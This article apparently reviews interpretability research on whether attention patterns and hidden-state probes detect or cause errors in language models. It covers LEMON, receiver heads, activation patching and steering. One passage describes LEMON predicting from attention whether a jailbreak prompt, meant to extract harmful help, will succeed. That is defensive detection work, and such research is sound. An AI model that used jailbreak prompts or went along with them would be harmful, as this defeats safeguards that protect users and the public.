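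Some failures came from the threshold. On the shutdown task, the probes and GPT-5.2's confidence ratings had similar AUROCs, and the probes scored higher because their thresholds were better. On the reported-confidence task, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.6 on new data but a score near zero, because its threshold did not fit that data.

Predicting a number was even harder. When estimating the entropy of the model's answer distribution partway through a trace, the attention probe explained 42% of the variance on familiar questions, but its median result on the four new datasets was worse than always guessing the average. Average entropy was about 0.03 on one of these datasets and 0.45 on another, so a probe could detect relative uncertainty and still be far off on the absolute values.

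For the first two tasks in the table, the test traces were always about maths puzzles, and only the training data changed. Some probes did better after training on non-mathematical questions than on maths puzzles, probably because the non-mathematical questions were more varied. For the shutdown task, the maths training set had 3,726 examples from 31 puzzles, while the non-mathematical set had 5,696 examples from 772 prompts.

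None of the nine labels measures whether an answer is correct or its reasoning is valid. In the professor task, for example, the hint was always right, so correctness could not show whether the model had followed it. The benchmark shows how well these methods transfer in general, but answer quality could be easier or harder to predict.

### Why head numbers don't match between models

Although an attention weight means the same thing in every model, a head's index within its layer is arbitrary. A layer sums the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads 3 and 17, together with their matrices, would leave the model computing exactly the same function. Nothing in training makes two models put similar heads in the same place.

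*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva et al., 2026) gives an example with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Each model described a restaurant from a structured record that showed it was closed on Mondays, but both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. The researchers computed the lookback ratio of each head at the word "Sunday", which gave 1,024 values per model.

The correlation between the two sets of values, matched by layer and head number, was 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30 had nearly the highest possible ratio in Llama and a ratio close to zero in Mistral. Across 104 unsupported words that both models produced, the average correlation was 0.07 and the highest was 0.19. The models wrote different texts, which may have lowered the correlations somewhat. Running the same text through both models would remove that difference.

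A classifier trained on one model's lookback ratios gives each head its own weight, so on another model it applies those weights to unrelated heads. To address this, Bar-Shalom and colleagues matched layers by relative depth, then paired heads within the matched layers that had similar average lookback ratios. This raised the average AUROC on unseen models from 0.515 to 0.571.

### Removing the dependence on head order

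LEMON, the detector that Bar-Shalom and colleagues built, does not need to match heads at all. It applies the same small network to every head and then averages the results. In its simpler version, the score is essentially

$$s = g\left(\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} f\left(A^{l,h}, p\right)\right)$$

where $A^{l,h}$ is the attention table of head $h$ in layer $l$, $p$ is the list of token probabilities, and $f$ and $g$ are learned networks. Reordering the heads only changes the order of the terms in the sum. The formula also works for models with different numbers of layers and heads.

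Applying $f$ to each attention weight before averaging preserves more information than averaging the weights first. Suppose two heads give a token weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in one answer, and 0.5 and 0.5 in another. The average weight is 0.5 in both cases. If $f$ squares each weight before averaging, the results are 0.41 and 0.25. The first is higher because one head focused strongly on the token, so the detector can separate the two answers.

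To keep the computation small, LEMON drops attention weights below 0.1, merges the prompt into a single node, and groups the response into windows of eight tokens. The network $f$ passes information between nodes along the remaining links, using only earlier text, so the detector can score an answer as the model writes it. The second version of LEMON also passes information between layers and heads, still without depending on the order of the heads.

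In the main test, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained on five models and tested on a sixth, repeating this until they had tested on all six. The label indicated whether a source text supported each part of the answer.

| Detector | Average AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe, layer 24 | 0.514 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios with matched heads | 0.571 |
| Token probability, no training | 0.598 |
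| LEMON, simpler version | 0.694 |
| LEMON, version that mixes layers and heads | 0.678 |

The hidden-state result is an unfair test of probes. Individual entries of a hidden state have no shared meaning across models, so a probe trained on some models should fail on another unless the researcher first maps the models' hidden states onto each other. Layer 24 is also 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 60% of the way through Llama-2-13B. A fair test would use unlabelled text to learn such a map before applying the probe.

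### How much of the gain comes from attention

LEMON uses token probabilities as well as attention, so the table above does not show what attention contributes. The researchers also trained versions with some of the inputs or the structure removed:

| Version | Average AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| Attention and token probabilities | 0.694 |
| Attention only | 0.656 |
| Token probabilities only | 0.645 |
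| Both inputs, but dependent on head order | 0.587 |

The first two rows are for the simpler version of LEMON. Attention on its own still beats the untrained probability score by 0.058. But a network trained on token probabilities is a better baseline, and it does almost as well as one trained on attention. Adding attention to token probabilities improves the result by 0.049, about half of LEMON's apparent lead of 0.096. In the last row, removing the symmetry over head order reduced performance more than removing either input did.

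The largest gain came when both the model and the task were new. Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied their trained detectors to ten more models, bringing the total to 16, on two datasets of factual questions with no source text. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.538 for the untrained probability score, a gain of 0.139.

Each test set had only 53 to 100 answers, and for one model the probability score was far below chance, at 0.363. Without that model, the average gain would be about 0.11. LEMON did worse than the probability score on Phi-4-mini. The study has no attention-only result for this test, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from attention.

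A test on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model, gives cleaner evidence about attention. In this test, LEMON predicts from the prompt alone whether an attack will succeed. It assigns no probabilities to prompt tokens, so the result appears to rest entirely on attention. The version that mixes layers and heads reached an average AUROC of 0.650, compared with 0.585 for a simple measure of attention to the system prompt.

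These results are good evidence that some attention patterns mean similar things in different models. They do not yet show that the patterns track reasoning quality, because the labels concern source support, factual errors and jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-32B supplied the source-support labels for three of the six models, and an audit found that it often flagged statements the source supported. The results also provide no evidence about early layers, because the simpler version treats every layer alike.

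The advantage also shrinks once labels are available. Bar-Shalom and colleagues retrained LEMON with an extra output for adapting it to a new model, and compared it with an ordinary classifier on lookback ratios, giving both the same labelled examples from that model. With ten examples, the simpler version of LEMON was ahead by 0.022, and with more, the two were about equal.

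## Testing whether the model uses the signal

A detector can pass every test described so far even if the model doesn't use the signal the detector reads. For example, if a model does badly on chemistry questions, a probe can predict its errors by recognizing those questions. But erasing the topic information the probe reads would not make the model better at chemistry.

Researchers can test whether a feature predicts answer quality using only held-out answers. To show that the model computes with the feature, they need an intervention, in which they remove or disturb the feature and check whether the output changes. It is harder still to show that a specific change to the feature produces a specific change in the answer, such as from wrong to right, because most disturbances make a model worse.

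### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights mostly fail to explain predictions. The dispute over this claim centred on an older design with a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time.

Jain and Wallace argue from two premises. The first is that an explanation should agree with other measures of which words matter, such as how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted. They found that attention weights often disagreed with these measures. The second premise is that an explanation should be exclusive, so if very different weights give the same prediction, the original weights cannot be the reason for it. They searched for such alternatives and often found them. These alternatives can exist because different weights can produce the same average. For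 example, if three words have the values 2, 2 and 0, the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of 1.8, and so do 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence for the first premise but rejected the second, arguing that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real model computes them from its trained parameters. They therefore trained a second model to copy the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the original's.

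On film reviews, the second model had almost the same F1 score as the original (0.905 and 0.902), although their attention weights differed by 0.615 on a measure with a maximum of 0.693. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each model's attention weights to guide a simpler network that sees every word without its context. This network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second model's weights. The original attention evidently captured something about which words matter, even though the model could have made the same predictions without it.

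The two sides disagree partly about what an explanation should provide. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible account of a prediction from a faithful account of how the model reached it. Their results suggest that attention may provide the first but cast doubt on whether it provides the second. Neither paper tested whether attention differs between right and wrong answers, so the dispute does not settle whether attention is useful for telling them apart. The results also don't apply directly to transformers, where changing the attention weights in one layer changes the input to all later layers.

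### Switching off receiver heads

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, intervened in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They first averaged each head's attention weights between each pair of sentences, then computed how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. In some heads, a few sentences received far more than the rest. They call these heads receiver heads and find them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the others. Receiver heads attend mostly to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check a result, and much less to calculations.

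To test whether the model depends on these heads, the researchers switched off those with the highest kurtosis and had the model attempt 32 maths problems 16 times each. As a control, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers, though the two sets overlapped somewhat in layers where most heads were receivers. With no heads switched off, accuracy was 64.1%.

| Heads switched off, of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
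|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The 9.6-percentage-point gap in the second row is statistically significant (p = 0.02), so receiver heads seem to matter more than other heads. But removing the control heads caused a loss of 26.8 points, nearly three quarters of the 36.4 lost by removing the receiver heads. Most of the loss therefore comes from removing over a quarter of all heads, whichever they are. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The experiment does not test whether strongly focused receiver heads indicate a good solution.

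Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much individual sentences influence later ones. They replaced a sentence with one of a different meaning, let the model continue many times, and recorded which later sentences still appeared. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with its influence. They also tried a more direct intervention, hiding a sentence from all later tokens in every head, and its results agreed about as weakly with those from replacement (0.20 on average). Attention is therefore a weak signal of which sentences matter. Even that signal is uncertain, because receiver-head scores also depend on a sentence's position in the trace, and hiding a sentence creates a situation that did not occur in the model's training.

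### Changing the reasoning behind an answer

The heads whose attention moved through the written reasoning, which Zhang and colleagues call reasoning-focus heads, are in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Some heads in the first layers also attended heavily to the reasoning, but only because they spread their attention over almost everything and the reasoning was long.

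One example shows how a reasoning-focus head might help with debugging. A small model dropped the constant −24 from an algebra answer after writing "C is 0" in its reasoning. Averaged over all heads, attention at that point went mostly to nearby words, but one head in layer 16 attended about five times as strongly as the average head to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ could be ignored. The model may have confused the zero cubic term with the constant, but the attention alone does not prove that the remark caused the mistake.

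To test for causes, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. They built pairs of matched prompts, for example one asking whether 5 or 6 is the number of sides of a pentagon and one asking the same about a hexagon. If $D$ is the score of one answer minus the score of the other, the effect of a patch is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{before}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{before}}}$$

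where "source" is the run that supplies the hidden state. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the patched run favours the source run's answer as strongly as the source run does.

Copying the hidden state of a single number in the written reasoning had an effect of up to about 0.5. If both runs favour their own answers equally strongly, an effect of 0.5 leaves the model undecided between the two answers. This is a large effect for one token and good evidence that these models use their written reasoning when they answer.

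Patching the reasoning had an effect in lower layers. This effect faded around the middle of the network, where patching the last tokens of the answer began to have an effect. Information seems to move from the reasoning to the answer at that depth, which is also where the reasoning-focus heads are. However, the researchers patched whole hidden states rather than individual heads, so other heads in the same layers could be responsible. Switching off the reasoning-focus heads during the same experiment would test whether they move the information.

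### Necessary for right and wrong answers alike

Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of image patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, yet the sharpness of attention did not predict whether an answer was right. Hiding the same number of random patches would show how much of the loss depends on where the attention fell.

A model can depend on an attention head whose attention weights don't predict whether the answer is correct. Suppose a head copies a number from the question to the position where the model multiplies it. The head copies the right number in all 100 test problems, but the feed-forward block multiplies correctly in only 70. Switching off the head would lower accuracy from 70% to about zero. But its attention weights look the same in the 70 successes and the 30 failures, so their AUROC for predicting correctness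 is 0.5. Attention can reveal an error only if the model retrieved the wrong thing or if the error changed what the model retrieved afterwards.

When PaliGemma was asked whether a dog in a picture was wearing a collar, its attention was sharply focused on a single region, but it wrongly answered "No". The score for "Yes" rose through the first ten layers, but "No" was ahead by layer 14. A map of the model's attention would have reassured a reader, but the hidden-state probe flagged the answer as unreliable.

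*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found something similar in text. The researchers told a model not to use a certain word and looked at cases where the model would otherwise very probably have used it. The banned word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages cover all heads, so a few heads could still differ. The cases were also labeled by obedience rather than answer quality.

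Hidden states can have the opposite problem, because a probe may find a clear signal in values that have little effect on the model's accuracy. Mann and colleagues' best probe for Qwen2-VL had an AUROC of 0.971. When they switched off the ten entries of the layer-25 hidden state that a probe relied on most, the model's accuracy did not change. It also did not fall when they switched off 2,000 of the 3,584 entries at random, although this test had only 100 questions. The model may have copies of this information elsewhere. LLaVA was slightly more fragile, answering four fewer of 200 questions correctly without the five entries its probe relied on most. Removing five random entries had no effect.

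### Errors that steering does not repair

If a probe can detect an error in the hidden states, pushing those states in the opposite direction might correct it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tests this on medical exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B. The main target is what Liu calls overthinking, where the model answers a question correctly in at least six of its ten attempts but gets it wrong in the attempt being examined. These errors should be the easiest to correct, since the model can find the right answer.

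A linear probe could tell overthinking from other errors, though not very well. It was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common kind. The abstract reports 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, but the paper's analysis gives a balanced accuracy of 62.3%.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{error}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{error}} \rVert}$$

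Here $\mu_{\text{correct}}$ and $\mu_{\text{error}}$ are the average hidden states of correct answers and of one kind of error, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Liu tried 29 configurations with different vectors, layers and strengths, and none reliably improved accuracy. Using the vector for each kind of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points on 1,273 questions (interval −2.8 to 2.4), and a vector common to all kinds of error lowered it by 12.1 points. The method was strong enough to affect the model's output, since 38% to 56% of answers changed in three configurations that Liu reran. The same code also changed how often the model refused requests.

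Liu also erased the overthinking direction from the hidden states, which fixed 131 answers and broke 177, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. Erasing random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. The model therefore seems to use something in the overthinking direction, even though pushing along it does not fix errors. The error signal may overlap with information needed for right answers, or the direction itself may be part of correct reasoning. Liu's data are consistent with both explanations. A version of the erasure that adjusts for the normal variation in hidden states lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

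The choice of layer does not explain why steering failed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe separated correct answers from overthinking best at layer 5 of 28, but steering at layers 5 to 18 changed accuracy by less than one point. Kirin's attempt to steer the looped model also failed, and Roy and colleagues report a similar result in *Detection Without Correction*. A more flexible intervention may work better. When Liu trained a small network to adjust the hidden states, accuracy rose by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), but this result needs to be replicated because it came after so many attempts.

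The hidden states were still useful for deciding when not to answer. A probe for final correctness at layer 21 of 32 had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, compared with 0.569 for the best of five baselines based on output uncertainty. Keeping only the 60% of answers with the highest scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points to 72.3%. The model's stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC (0.635), but eliciting it requires a different prompt.

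Using a probe to choose among answers, rather than to change them, can also improve accuracy. Liu sampled ten answers per question and kept the one with the highest probe score, which raised accuracy by 5.3 points. A simple majority vote over ten answers raised it by 7.4 points.

### When the right value is there but the answer is wrong

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studies errors where the right answer is in the prompt. A typical prompt assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and then asks for the first key's value. There are about 50 possible values, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time.

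With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in only 20% of trials. The researchers trained a linear probe to identify the right value in trials where the model had output a wrong one. The probe's accuracy was 73.9% at the final layer but only 8.3% at the middle layer, so here the useful information reaches the last token late in the network. With 512 tokens of filler, the final-layer probe's accuracy fell to 39.0%.

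Karim and colleagues describe the right value as present but not used, and estimate the gap with Fano's inequality. If there are $M$ equally likely values and a predictor is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, its output carries at least

$$\ln M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln(M-1)$$

nats of information about the right value, where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\varepsilon$. This gives about 0.45 for the model's choice among the possible values and 2.32 for the probe. The second number is only a rough guide because the probe was tested only on the model's errors.

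Saying the right value was "not used" may also be too strong. The final hidden state determines the scores of all possible next tokens, so the right value may be readable there because its score was a close second. In another run with the same amount of filler, the right value scored on average 1.81 below the highest-scoring alternative, which makes it about six times less probable. The model may have used the right value and still given more weight to the wrong one.

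Karim and colleagues copied activations from successful runs into failed ones. In three model families, they found that late attention layers restored the right value and late feed-forward blocks corrupted it. Late-layer attention therefore does not appear to cause the errors, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. A detector that used only attention could easily miss these errors.

With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct pairing every 128 tokens raised the number of right answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that distance caused the problem, but repeating the pairing cannot repair unknown errors because the reminder contains the answer. The researchers also designed controls with sham and wrong reminders but report results only for the true ones.

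### What the gain from self-reading scores shows

Chen and colleagues used their self-reading pattern to choose examples for a steering vector, which improved accuracy. They ranked solutions by a score that combines the movement of the centroid with labels for good and bad passages, then kept the 80% of correct solutions with the highest scores and the 80% of incorrect ones with the lowest. The simplest version of the steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. On their three main benchmarks, the largest gain over the unsteered model was 2.6 percentage points, from 85.8% to 88.4% on GSM8K.

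Most of that gain does not depend on self-reading. The same steering method reached 87.5% without selecting examples by their scores, so the selection added 0.9 points. In all 27 comparisons of this kind, the selection added between 0.6 and 1.4 points. This consistency is encouraging, but the improvements are small. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the selection led to three to five more correct answers.

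The attention part of the score seems to contribute. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, the simplest steering method reached 86.7%. Selecting examples by the movement of attention alone raised this to 87.6%, and adding the labels for good and bad passages raised it to 88.1%.

The gain does not show that orderly attention produces right answers. The two groups differ in correctness as well as in self-reading, and the method changes hidden states, not attention weights. Orderly attention may simply identify clean, typical solutions, which would make good steering examples whatever causes the pattern. Selecting the same number of examples by length or token confidence would test this explanation. Measuring whether attention moves through the reasoning more steadily after steering would also help. Chen and colleagues report that confidence rose slightly, from 82.8% to 84.1%, but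 confidence doesn't measure how attention moves.

Chen and colleagues' results also limit what we can conclude from Liu's. Ordinary steering with correct and incorrect examples helped in nearly all of their maths tests, so fixed vectors do not always fail. The two studies used different models, subjects and layers, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

### What detectors and explanations need

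A detector can work even if the model does not use the signal. If wrong answers are reliably longer, length is enough to flag them, even if shortening them would not correct them. The operator needs evidence that the detector works on new questions at a fixed threshold and improves detection when added to baselines that need less compute. Causal evidence may help predict whether the detector will work elsewhere, since a signal involved in producing the answer could be more stable than one tied to a dataset's wording. The evidence for this is mixed, since Campos and colleagues' causal features had a clear advantage in only one of two models.

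To show that a feature explains a model's performance, researchers need to intervene on that feature and compare the effect with a control of the same size, such as intervening on other heads from the same layers or random directions in the hidden state. The explanation must also cover why some attempts succeed and others fail, which an overall loss of accuracy doesn't show. One way to test whether good attention patterns lead to good reasoning, which none of these studies tried, is to take a failed attempt and replace the attention weights of a few heads with those from a successful attempt at a closely matched prompt. If good patterns do lead to good reasoning, the altered attempts should succeed more often than attempts that receive weights from another failure.
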